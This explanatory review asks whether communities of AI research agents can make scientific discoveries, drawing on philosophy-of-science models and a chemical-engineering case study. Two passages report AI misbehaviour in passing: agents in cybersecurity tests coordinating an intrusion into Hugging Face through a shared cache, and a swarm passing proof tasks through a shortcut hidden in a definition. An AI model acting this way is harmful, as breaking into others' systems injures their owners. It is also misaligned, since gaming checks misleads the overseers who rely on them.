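# Can autonomous AI research communities make scientific discoveries? The evidence from chemical engineering and other fields

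## What an AI research community is and what counts as a discovery

An AI research community is a group of AI programs that pick research questions, test their answers, write up their findings and criticise one another's work. People set the topic and pay for the computing but don't assign each task. The builders of these groups hope the programs will make new discoveries as well as speed up laboratory work, and some say their programs have already made discoveries.

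The idea is older than today's language models. In the 2000s, the robot scientist Adam proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them with laboratory robots and used the results to update the probability of each. Its successor, Eve, screened drug candidates. King's group built both, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the modern self-driving laboratory back to Eve. Such a laboratory joins automated equipment to software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Systems built on language models followed from 2023, including Coscientist and ChemCrow in chemistry. In 2024, the AI Scientist automated the path from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper.

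### From a single agent to a community

A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text, and with further training it can reason, write code and use tools. An agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools and memory. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action, such as a literature search or a command to a simulator. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. This loop lets an agent work on one task for hours or days.

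Groups of agents differ mainly in who decides what happens next. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe four arrangements:

- A pipeline runs through fixed stages for one project: one agent searches the literature, another writes the code, another drafts the paper.
- A planner is a supervising agent that tells every other agent what to do. It has to know in advance which questions will pay off, and in research nobody knows that.
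- A swarm is many agents in a shared environment with no institutions at all. It tends to duplicate effort and to herd.
- A society consists of lasting agents with stable identities, working under explicit rules for review, reputation, money and shared memory.

In the society that Asaria and colleagues built, a human governor posts a call for proposals with a budget. Each lead agent decides whether to apply and must give written reasons if it declines. Three judge agents score every proposal separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time. Sceptic agents compete for the same budget to replicate or refute earlier results, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. A library keeps the papers for later projects to cite. The governor controls the calls, the invitations, the judges' instructions and the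 total budget, but does not assign topics to the lead agents.

"Agent community" is a looser term for several agents that exchange findings or criticism and build on each other's work, with no single planner assigning every step. The society is its most elaborate form. In practice, one arrangement can contain another, and the categories overlap. Within each of the society's funded projects, a lead agent directs about a hundred others as a pipeline. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave their swarms little more than a field, a folder of papers and some software, but one of their few rules, that a fresh agent must review every result, is already a kind of institution. A swarm can also develop an organisation that nobody designed. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it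 to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asaria and colleagues report that within days the agents had a division of labour and an agent that assigned tasks.

The case against planners and swarms so far rests mostly on argument, because Asaria and colleagues had not yet compared their society with either on an equal computing budget.

### One turn of the research cycle

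Research is a cycle, and agents can now attempt every stage of it. The table uses the example of a hypothetical group of agents studying a catalyst that loses activity over time.

| Stage | What the agents do | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask why activity falls faster when the feed gas is damp | The choice of field, goal and budget |
| Hypothesis | Propose that water makes the metal particles clump together | Often a starting idea, or the pick from a list |
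| Test | Plan runs with dry and damp gas, and simulate them or send them to a robot | Approval of the design; care of the equipment |
| Analysis | Fit the rate of decay and compare it with the prediction | Judgement calls, such as how to treat noise |
| Paper | Draft the text and figures | The decision on what merits publication |
| Review | Look for errors and for earlier work | The final word on correctness and originality |

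People are involved mostly at the start and end of the research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 24 working systems, most of them in machine-learning research, and found that 21 had at least one disclosed point of human input, such as a topic, a template, a baseline paper or approval of each step. At the highest level of autonomy described in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, the researcher still provides an idea or a well-posed question. The agent then runs experiments for hours or days, after which the researcher checks correctness, confirms originality and decides what to publish. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system with seven settings for human involvement, one of which pauses only for literature screening, experiment design and a final quality review.

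Autonomy also varies within a single project. Contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a project to build a language model with AI help, rated the AI's independence on a scale with a maximum of 5. Their ratings for running experiments went as high as level 4, where the AI plans and executes within objectives that people set. Their ratings for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms were generally 2 and never above 3.

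Sources disagree about whether the work needs these people. *AutoResearchClaw* argues that full automation lowers quality at the points where knowledge of the field matters. Gusev and Bernal Neira came to nearly the opposite view after spending months building tools that kept them closely involved, because the agents became far more productive once the two researchers stepped back. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns quality and the second mostly concerns volume. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in the work they had checked, but they had not finished checking. Surveys of the field still expect people to be involved at the start and end of the research cycle. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, expect the scientist to set goals and validate results, and Guo, Di and colleagues (2026),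 in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, leave problem framing, critical judgement and accountability to people.

Results must also change the next hypothesis, which closes the cycle. Nine of the systems that Ding and colleagues coded feed results back into the next step. In seven of them, an internal score triggers the next run, and in one, the published material does not show how the loop works. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform that predates LLM agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment. These labels are rough, since a second coder who read only the abstracts assigned the same autonomy level only half the time.

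### Four questions about a result

The word "discovery" combines four questions: whether a result is new, whether it is true, whether it matters, and whether it was made by the agents or by their human operators (the people who set them up, fund them and may select among their results). King wants novelty, correctness, significance and autonomy reported separately, with good reason, because none of them implies another. How independently a system works, for example, doesn't determine whether its findings are important.

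In a hypothetical case, a company asks a group of agents for a cheaper way to make an ester used in plastics. The agents propose forty additives for the acid resin that catalyses the reaction. After a round of robot-run tests, they report that a trace of a zirconium salt raises the yield from 71% to 78%. Two outside laboratories repeat the runs and see the same gain, so the result is true. It also matters, at least to the company, which sells the ester by the tonne. But a librarian then finds a 1974 patent describing the same salt in the same reaction, so the finding is not new. The logs also show that the agents had ranked the salt thirty-first of forty, and that a company chemist moved it to the top on a hunch. The agents supplied the candidate and the tests, but the chemist made the decisive choice, so the result is at best partly the agents' own.

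Novelty is hard to establish. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that most AI research systems search an academic index and ask an LLM judge (an LLM used to score the output of other models) whether anything they found is too close to the proposal. It adds that human experts often disagree about what counts as new, and it proposes judging each claim in a proposal separately. This would help in the ester case, where the salt is already known but a claim about why it works on a solid resin might be new. King asks for a prior-art search (a search for earlier work that already contains the result) covering patents and databases as well as papers. Even then, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, "new" only means that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach.

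A result can also be correct without being important. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a partly automated screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries.

Gusev and Bernal Neira would drop the question of who made a result, arguing that people can check whether it is correct, new and useful without knowing who or what produced it. That is right for anyone who wants to use the result, but the question still matters for deciding whether agents can discover things, because a sceptic can always credit the humans. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) makes this point about older machine-made conjectures. Since people supervised the work, one can maintain that people made the conjectures with AI as a tool. The remedy is a record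 of who decided what. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a report, drawn from the record of the collaboration, that assigns each decision to the person or the AI. Not every human act should count equally, though. As King points out, replacing a reagent bottle is not the same as providing the decisive idea.

### Solving a posed problem and posing a new one

Structured problem-solving is work on a question already posed, with a known way to judge which answers are better. Hypothesis generation means choosing a question worth asking and proposing a testable answer.

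Suppose an engineer has a reactor that turns a gas A into a product B. The engineer can change the temperature *T*, the pressure *p* and the time *τ* that the gas spends in the reactor, and wants to find the values within the safety limits that maximize the yield *Y*(*T*, *p*, *τ*), the share of A that ends up as B. Each run gives a single number, the yield. A program with no knowledge of chemistry can search for the best values by fitting a statistical curve to the runs so far, trying the settings where the predicted yield is high or most uncertain, and repeating.

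Now suppose every textbook describes A turning into B on the surface of the catalyst, but an agent proposes that the surface only makes a short-lived intermediate, which drifts off and becomes B in the gas. No score rewards this idea in advance, and the existing yield data may fit both explanations equally well. The agent has to find an experiment that would distinguish them, which would not be worth running unless someone doubted the textbooks. For example, adding empty heated space behind the catalyst should yield extra B if the last step happens in the gas, but make no difference if everything happens on the surface.

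The difference is one of degree. The engineer could let the agents choose among two hundred listed catalysts as well as the settings, or let them propose catalysts that are not on the list. The agents might then explain why the best catalyst works, and later devise a measurement that no existing instrument makes. At each step the agents define more of the problem themselves. King describes this in terms of language, saying that a system that can vary only numbers can discover only settings, while one that can invent new entities and mechanisms can restate the problem itself. Even Adam falls somewhere in the middle of this scale, because it formed real hypotheses about genes but chose its tests from one family of yeast-growth experiments that people had defined. Optimisation can also lead to a question worth asking, when the best yield occurs where the accepted mechanism predicts a poor one.

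Current agents seem stronger at more structured tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites a benchmark of 26 scientific tasks on which agents optimised well but were substantially weaker than humans at insight and discovering mechanisms. The builders of Cyber Academia, a simulated community of chemical engineering experts from 2025, concede a similar weakness.

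### What decides whether a result is right

A verifier is whatever decides whether a result is right. Ding and colleagues rank verifiers on an eight-step ladder by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to get a pass it hasn't earned. Proof checkers are at the top and a model's own opinion is at the bottom. The table instead lists checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and shows how much certainty each one gives.

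| Verifier | Cost of one check | Certainty | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Very low, once the proof is in formal code | Highest, but only for mathematics | Whether the formal statement is the claim anyone meant |
| Automated test of a program | Very low | High for the cases tested | All other cases |
| LLM judge | Very low | Lowest | Nearly everything |
| Process simulator | Low to moderate | Good if its equations are right | Anything missing from the equations |
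| Expert reader | Days of skilled time | Moderate | Errors the reader missed |
| Bench experiment | Days to months, plus materials | High for the effect measured | Behaviour at larger scale; often the cause |
| Pilot plant (a small working version of a factory process) | Highest | High for whether the process runs at scale | Often the cause |

A more expensive check is not necessarily a more reliable one. The proof checker is cheap and nearly infallible, but it can only check the statement it is given. In one 2026 swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, 34 of 71 tasks in the proof language Lean passed through a shortcut hidden in a definition. Expert reviewers cost far more, yet in the controlled trials they cite, reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. Adding LLM judges doesn't help much if the judges are alike. The nine judges on one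 panel made the same mistakes so often that together they were worth about two independent votes. This is a problem for any community that relies on similar models to review each other's work.

Ding and colleagues put simulators and physical measurements on the same step of their ladder, which overrates simulators for chemical engineering. A process simulator calculates the consequences of the reactions and physical data that someone entered. It can confirm that a new temperature raises the yield under those equations, but it cannot reveal a reaction that the equations leave out. A simulator is therefore a good way to check an improvement in yield but almost no use for checking an unsuspected mechanism, which needs a bench experiment designed to distinguish between the competing explanations.

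One result can also contain claims that have passed very different checks. If agents report that a reactor's yield rose by five percentage points because of a gas-phase intermediate, a careful bench run can settle whether the yield rose. The intermediate remains a guess until someone tests for it, even if the yield increase is confirmed.

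## Theoretical arguments for and against discovery by groups of agents

The main argument for using a group of agents is that research involves a lot of guessing, and a group can make and check more guesses than one agent can. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* argues that well-designed groups could help science generate and verify more hypotheses. The main argument against is that the agents usually run on the same model or similar ones, so even a hundred of them may make similar guesses and miss similar errors. Simple arithmetic makes both arguments more precise, and philosophers of science have modelled the same problem in human communities.

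### What a group could add

Suppose each guess at a better catalyst has a 1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of *n* independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 63% for 100 guesses and over 99.9% for 1,000. But if the 1,000 guesses are not independent and contain only 50 different ideas, the chance falls to about 40%.

Someone still has to pick out the right guesses. Of a thousand different guesses, about 10 will be right. If a verifier passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong guesses get through, and only one in six of the guesses it passes is right. If it passes only 0.1% of the wrong ones, ten out of eleven are right. Adding agents increases discoveries and false alarms in the same proportion, so a bigger group with a poor verifier leaves people with more of both to sort out.

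Criticism by other agents is one way to improve the verifier. A fresh reviewer can start from the result alone, without the faulty reasoning in the record of the agent that made the mistake. If each reviewer catches 30% of errors, roughly what human reviewers managed in the trials with planted errors, ten reviewers would together catch 97% if they worked independently, but only 30% if they all noticed the same errors.

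Groups might also combine ideas from different fields, although this is mostly an argument for language models and only partly for groups of them. A catalyst specialist whose reaction works poorly in damp gas may not know that membrane researchers have a film that removes water at high temperature. A single model has already been trained on text about both subjects. Telling one copy to act as the catalyst expert and another as the membrane expert adds no new knowledge, though it may direct their attention usefully. A group has more to combine when its members have different papers, tools or experimental records.

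### How many opinions a panel is worth

The cost of similarity is easy to calculate for a panel of reviewers. Suppose *n* reviewers each score a paper, and each score equals the paper's true merit plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance *σ*², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average score is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

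[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent reviewers has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, 100 reviewers are equivalent to about 9 independent reviewers when the correlation *r* is 0.1 (100/10.9), and to about 2 when *r* is 0.5 (100/50.5). The number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many reviewers join, so at a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 reviewers to 1,000 adds almost nothing. The panel of nine LLM judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes would have a correlation of about 0.44.

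The formula assumes that every pair of reviewers is equally similar and that the panel takes a plain average. Real panels are messier, but the formula still shows that lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 helps a hundred-member panel far more than adding any number of members. Using models from different developers is one obvious approach, although Asaria and colleagues warn that agents start out alike even across model families.

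Discussion can also make agents' judgements more correlated. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which LLM agents changed their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident, and others in which populations of individually unbiased agents developed strong collective biases. Reviewers should therefore commit to a judgement before they see anyone else's.

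Giving reviewers different evidence may work better than giving them different personalities. Agents without instruments all depend on the published record, which contains mistakes and leaves out many failed experiments. Reasoning and calculating from that record may be enough in mathematics. In chemistry, a hundred agents that have read the same wrong rate constant will agree on the wrong reactor temperature. If another agent can measure the rate, its errors will be independent of the published mistake, so its result may be better evidence than the agreement of the other hundred.

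### Kitcher on dividing the work

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) considers why a community should split its effort even when everyone agrees which method is best. In its example, chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models from toy parts. Crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so all of them choose it. If only building models would have worked, the community never finds the structure.

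In his simplest version, *n* workers on a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. Each new worker adds less than the last. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two probabilities. With *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

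*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

With 50 workers, *k* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the chance of success is about 60% if everyone uses the better method. Under the formula's allocation, 28 workers use the better method and 22 use the worse one, which raises the chance to 83%. Those 22 workers add 27 percentage points on the worse method, but would have added only about three on the better one.

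Kitcher argues that selfish chemists may reach nearly this split by themselves. Suppose they all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each chemist then has a smaller chance of winning with a crowded method, so some will switch to the other. With the numbers above, they settle into groups of 36 and 14, which gives the community an 81% chance of success. This process can fail in a large community if a method needs a critical mass of workers, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

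This argument depends on a motive that LLM agents don't automatically have. Lee and colleagues point out that agents with roles such as planner or reviewer often have no objectives of their own, only the system's collective goal. Such agents have no reason to avoid a crowded method. The grants in the society built by Asaria and colleagues could substitute for the prize if the agents respond to competition by spreading out across methods.

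The human operator could also assign the split. In Kitcher's model, the operator needs only a rough idea of which line of research will pay off. If *p*₂ were only 0.1, the formula would still put 16 of the 50 workers on the weaker method. The usual objection, that no planner knows which line will pay off, is much stronger when nobody has thought of the second method yet, a case the model leaves out.

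Agents do have one advantage over Kitcher's chemists in that they have no careers to protect. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to rule out continental drift, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it anyway. An operator can tell ten agents to keep working on a theory that seems to have been ruled out, and pay only for the computing.

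Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This is true of agents with a proof checker, but mostly not of agents proposing reaction mechanisms, since several mechanisms can fit the same data.

### Mavericks and followers

In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between known methods. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who first have to find the promising approaches. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid represents one approach to a research topic, meaning a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. A square's height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills.

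The scientists follow one of three rules. Controls climb by trial and error and ignore everyone else. Followers move towards the best neighbouring square someone has already tried. Mavericks prefer squares nobody has tried. In the original simulations, the mavericks did far better than the rest, and adding 10 of them to 400 followers raised the share of the hills the community explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

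*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) traced much of this to errors in the code. Followers were supposed to move to a tried square only if it was better than their current one, but the code used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". A lone follower on flat ground would therefore step back and forth forever between two equally good squares. The controls had a different problem, standing still 98% of the time on flat ground. The table gives the results for groups of ten before and after the repairs.

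| Rule | Both peaks found, Weisberg and Muldoon | Average steps | Both peaks found, Alexander and colleagues | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% of runs | 6,075 | 100% of runs | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

In the repaired simulations, mavericks did not help the followers explore more. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills without mavericks and 21% with 50 mavericks present, so all the gain in mixed groups came from the mavericks' own exploring. With 200 scientists, the controls, who ignored everybody, covered 84% of the hills in 200 steps, compared with 51% for mavericks and 29% for followers.

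Communities that mix bold and cautious agents may still be a good idea. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original model's result favouring mavericks to implausible modelling choices and presents another landscape model in which a mix helps, with one restriction. But there is little evidence for any particular ratio, so assigning these roles to agents is still experimental.

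Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists working on different things and scientists having different ways of choosing what to work on. For LLM agents, this distinction is probably more useful than the ratio. To show that a community may need only the first kind of difference, they simulated identical scientists who steer away from close neighbours and occasionally guess the direction of the nearest peak. Half the groups of 100 such scientists found both peaks within 37 steps, while it took 54 steps for half the groups of mavericks to do so. Copies of one model could therefore explore widely if something keeps them apart.

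Telling LLM agents to be bold may not be enough to make them explore different ideas. Simulated mavericks choose at random among untried squares, whereas copies of an LLM told to be original may all pick the same idea. Asaria and colleagues note that LLM-written research ideas duplicate one another heavily. Giving the agents a shared list of claimed topics, or assigning their starting points at random, would be closer to what the simulated scientists do.

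Weisberg and Muldoon also assume that research requires no resources and that every visit reveals an approach's true significance. Agents come close to meeting the first condition when they run short programs, but not when they need a laboratory, and they don't meet the second. Alexander and colleagues point out that errors could badly affect mavericks, who avoid squares that others have visited and so might never recheck a peak that somebody misjudged. An agent community therefore needs some members who recheck approaches that others have already tried.

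The smooth hills are another simplification. Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes in which the value of each choice depends on many others, just as a solvent can help one catalyst and ruin another. When these dependencies were random, copying other scientists' improvements made no meaningful difference to the final results. On a smoother version, copying cut the average search from 994 steps to 508. Chemistry surely contains both kinds of problem, and nobody can tell in advance which kind they are working on.

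### When sharing results does harm

Copying can also lead a whole group to the wrong answer. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on whichever treatment seems better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both experiments come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening.

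Each bad result is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse. Once all four have updated on both results, their probabilities are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, and further work on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test.

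Zollman then simulated small communities with different patterns of communication. Groups in which each member heard from only two neighbours settled on the better option more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else, but they took much longer.

Sparse networks do have an advantage, but only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) points out that the success rates of the two options in Zollman's simulations differed by a tenth of a percentage point. The paper reran the model with six researchers, each making 1,000 trials per round. When the options succeeded 50% and 51% of the time, the sparse network's advantage over the fully connected one was only about two percentage points, and at 50% and 53% it had effectively vanished. The advantage grew when each researcher had less data. Rosenstock and colleagues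 call reduced communication a robustly poor recommendation, although they accept that a community benefits from maintaining different opinions for a while.

The best-known historical example is also in doubt. Doctors long neglected the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and Zollman blamed this on the rapid acceptance of one negative study from 1954. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* examines the literature of the preceding decade and finds that researchers had already abandoned the idea.

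How much agents should share probably depends on the verifier. A process simulator can return thousands of precise results, so agents using one should share everything. A laboratory that can do only a dozen noisy runs a month is closer to Zollman's conditions, especially if the catalysts it compares perform almost equally well. In that case, it makes sense to let two or three groups work separately for a time. Asaria and colleagues do something similar by holding conferences at intervals, so that agents can test different approaches for a while before they all see which one is ahead.

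However, Zollman's researchers start with randomly different beliefs, and copies of one model may not. If all four researchers had started at 0.49, none of them would ever have tested the new treatment, however they communicated. Restricting communication preserves existing disagreement, so if the agents begin in agreement, the operator has to create some disagreement, for instance by requiring some agents to test options they consider inferior.

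### Whether a model trained on old text can produce something new

A more radical objection is that these agents can't discover anything, however their operators organise them. A language model learns from existing text, and a discovery is by definition missing from that text. So, the argument goes, the model can only repeat or blend what people already know.

Agents may make a discovery even if the language model they use is very unlikely to write it. The model gives some probability to sentences that nobody has written, and people see it write new sentences every day. A verifier can accept a true and important sentence however improbable it was. Whether the agents find such a sentence depends on how many attempts they can make and check. An idea that turns up once in a million attempts is within reach if a computer can check each attempt in a fraction of a second, but not if each check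 takes a week in the laboratory.

Search becomes far more powerful when the verifier can also confirm partial progress. Suppose a result requires ten unusual steps, and the model proposes the right next step once in a hundred attempts. The chance of getting all ten right in a single attempt is 1 in 10²⁰. But if a verifier confirms each step before the agent tries the next, the whole chain takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Search with a verifier can therefore leave the training distribution, the range of text that training made likely. Developers can also retrain the model on its successes, which makes the once-rare steps common. Machine-found proofs of open problems have refuted the strong form of the objection.

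A weaker form of the argument still holds, and it matters for chemistry. Training makes the conventional answer the likely first guess for every copy of the model, and stepwise search needs some signal that an unconventional step was a good one. In the earlier example of a reaction that finishes in the gas, no score improves when an agent first questions the textbook mechanism. The agent has to propose the unlikely mechanism and then persuade someone to fund an experiment. Its operator can ask for a thousand unlikely mechanisms, but a laboratory with time for twenty experiments needs a way to choose among them, and the ranking will probably come from the same model that assigned them low probabilities.

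## A simulated community of chemical engineering experts

Cyber Academia is a simulated town in which LLM agents play experts in chemical engineering. Its developers released it in October 2025 and describe it as a viable route towards autonomous discovery in their field. The design relies on two of the theoretical arguments for groups, that agents do better when they can draw on specialist evidence and that a group can combine ideas from different fields. The developers support both with scores for the quality of the agents' conversations. They report no new compound, improved process or tested hypothesis.

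### The experts and their libraries

The town has seven experts, each with a three-letter code. MDE designs molecules, TME studies theoretical mechanisms and PSE handles process safety. QCE's field is close to process safety, and RME's is close to theoretical mechanisms. The other two are ERE and POE. The developers later added a collaboration agent to help experts from different fields understand each other. The format resembles AI Town, a general framework for simulated towns in which LLM characters meet and talk without continuous human direction.

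Each expert draws on a library of literature from its own field through retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into chunks of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, and compares each chunk with the question under discussion. Before the expert answers, the software gives its model the five most similar chunks, leaving out any with a similarity score below 0.75. The model therefore receives at most about 1,900 words of literature per search, less than most research articles contain.

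The developers also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on specialist text) and added knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. For instance, a link might record that sulfur can replace nitrogen next to a copper atom, or that one reaction competes with another. An agent can follow these links to connect facts that don't appear together in any single passage.

Retrieval of this kind works best on questions that somebody has already answered. A search for text that resembles the question will easily find a paper on the same catalyst, but it may miss one that solves the same difficulty in another field under another name. In the earlier example of a catalyst that works poorly in damp gas, the search would find papers on damp catalysts, but text about the membrane researchers' film for removing water might well score below 0.75. A lower threshold would let in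 more distant ideas, along with a lot of irrelevant text.

### Two rounds of talk about a copper catalyst

The developers first ran the town without the libraries and collected 1,200 rounds of dialogue. They then added the libraries, fine-tuning and knowledge graphs all at once and collected another 1,200 rounds under the same conditions. Each run lasted three days, or one round every three or four minutes.

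In the developers' main example, the theoretical mechanism expert and the molecular design expert discuss a catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into useful chemicals with electricity. The same electricity can also produce hydrogen gas, so a good catalyst has to speed up the carbon dioxide reaction while suppressing the hydrogen one.

Without libraries, the two experts talked in abstractions, never reached the technical question and agreed to talk the next day. With libraries, the mechanism expert brought up recent research on the competition between the reactions, and the design expert brought up experimental data on copper bonded to nitrogen. Within two rounds they settled on a specific reaction site, Cu-N₃S₁, a single copper atom bonded to three nitrogen atoms and one sulfur atom.

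The second conversation is plainly better, but it's harder to say how much the libraries helped in general. An LLM scored the dialogues from 1 to 100, and the seven experts' scores rose by 10–15% on average. At that rate, a score of 70 would have risen to between 77 and 81. That seems a small gain for going from no answer to a specific design. Either the developers picked an unusually striking pair of dialogues, or the score doesn't depend much on whether the agents solve the problem.

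The score could easily have this second fault because it combines the fluency of the exchange, the speed of response and the coordination between agents with the correctness, feasibility and completeness of the solution. A dialogue could score higher by running more smoothly, even if the chemistry stayed the same. LLM judges are also weak at checking correctness, and retrieved passages supply the technical vocabulary and precise numbers that make an answer look right.

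The developers go further and conclude that the libraries ensure the agents' technical judgements rest on verifiable evidence. A rise in the dialogue score can't establish that. Someone would have to check a sample of the agents' claims against the passages they retrieved and count how often the passages support the claims.

The developers also added everything at once, so it is impossible to tell which addition helped. Retrieval might account for the whole gain, making the fine-tuning and the graphs unnecessary. Some of the gain might have been possible without any of them. The developers blame the earlier failures on hallucination, which usually means that a model states something false as fact. Putting off a discussion until tomorrow is a different failure, and an instruction to name a specific structure before ending the conversation might have prevented it.

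### The copper site in earlier literature

The site the experts chose had been in the literature for five years. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) made it and worked out its structure in *Engineering unsymmetrically coordinated Cu-S1N3 single atom sites with enhanced oxygen reduction activity*. They used it for a different reaction, the reduction of oxygen in fuel cells and metal-air batteries.

Chemists had also used this copper site to reduce carbon dioxide. *Asymmetric Coordination Environment Engineering of Atomic Catalysts for CO2 Reduction*, a 2023 review by Hou, Ding and colleagues, describes a material that combines the site with small clusters of copper atoms, and reproduces a diagram of it from 2021. Because of the clusters, the material is not quite the catalyst the agents proposed, but it has the same site and purpose.

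The reasoning behind the design was equally familiar. In catalysts of this type, a single metal atom usually sits in a sheet of carbon with four nitrogen atoms around it. Nitrogen attracts electrons strongly, and Hou and colleagues explain that this symmetrical arrangement can hold the reaction's intermediate products with the wrong strength, which slows the reaction. Sulfur attracts electrons less strongly, so replacing one of the nitrogens with it changes the electron density around the metal and therefore how strongly the intermediates bind.

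By 2023, chemists had tried the swap on several metals. In one of the review's examples, a catalyst with bismuth bonded to three nitrogens and one sulfur used up to 98.3% of the electric current to make carbon monoxide from carbon dioxide. In *A replacement strategy for regulating local environment of single-atom Co-SxN4−x catalysts*, Pei, Shang and colleagues made cobalt sites with zero to three sulfur atoms, and the site with one sulfur was the best at the same conversion.

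The developers fairly describe Cu-N₃S₁ as a practical solution based on the literature, and a system that quickly finds a sensible design could save a chemist some reading. But the suggestion is very weak evidence of discovery, because the experts had libraries to search and the same site may have appeared in their models' training data.

A better test of invention would use a problem whose answer appeared only after the models' training ended, and would keep that answer out of the libraries. Hiding the papers on this copper site wouldn't be enough, because the models might have memorized them during training.

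The suggestion is also far from a finished catalyst, because naming the site isn't enough to predict what the catalyst will produce. Hou and colleagues give the example of tin, which mostly makes formic acid and hydrogen when it has four nitrogen neighbours, but mainly makes carbon monoxide when oxygen replaces one of them. For copper, the distance between sites can also matter. They describe another study whose calculations suggest that closely packed copper sites with two nitrogens each favour ethylene, while sparser sites tend to give products with a single carbon atom. Before testing the agents' proposal, someone would have to choose the density of copper atoms, the carbon support, the electrolyte and the voltage.

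Shang and colleagues' work on a different reaction gives some idea of what the testing involves. They trapped copper in a porous framework, added sulfur and heated the mixture to 950 °C. To identify the product, they compared its X-ray absorption with simulations of copper with zero, one, two and three sulfur neighbours. The simulation with one sulfur fitted best.

They also made a comparison catalyst in which the sulfur was in the surrounding carbon and the copper had only nitrogen neighbours. It was more active than a catalyst with no sulfur, but less active than the one with sulfur bonded to the copper. This is good evidence that the copper-sulfur bond itself contributes to the activity. Two agents can propose such an explanation in conversation, but testing it requires laboratory experiments.

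### A translator between fields

With the libraries in place, the developers noticed that experts from different fields often talked past each other. In their example, the molecular design expert and the process safety expert discussed fluorinated organophosphates as additives for a battery's electrolyte, the material that carries charge between the electrodes. Both made sensible points but didn't use each other's. The design expert talked about excessive growth of the film that forms on an electrode and how well the battery would survive repeated charging, while the safety expert talked about temperature limits and the risks of large-scale production.

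The collaboration agent is meant to solve this problem through ontology engineering, by which the developers mean building a shared model of several fields by formally defining their concepts, the relationships between those concepts and the constraints on them. For example, a molecular designer might describe an additive's stability by the energy needed to break its weakest bond, and a safety engineer by the temperature at which a stored drum of it starts to heat itself. A shared model would link both descriptions to the same decomposition reaction and record that a weaker bond generally means a lower safe temperature. The designer could then use the plant's temperature limit to set a minimum bond strength.

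In the battery discussion, the collaboration agent translated the design expert's concerns about molecular stability into targets for controlling risk in the plant, and the safety expert's standards for a feasible process into constraints on the molecule's structure. The design expert then allowed for safety when optimising the molecule, and the safety expert based its risk controls on how the molecule behaves. The developers call the result practical and feasible, but they base this on the discussion alone and report no test of an additive.

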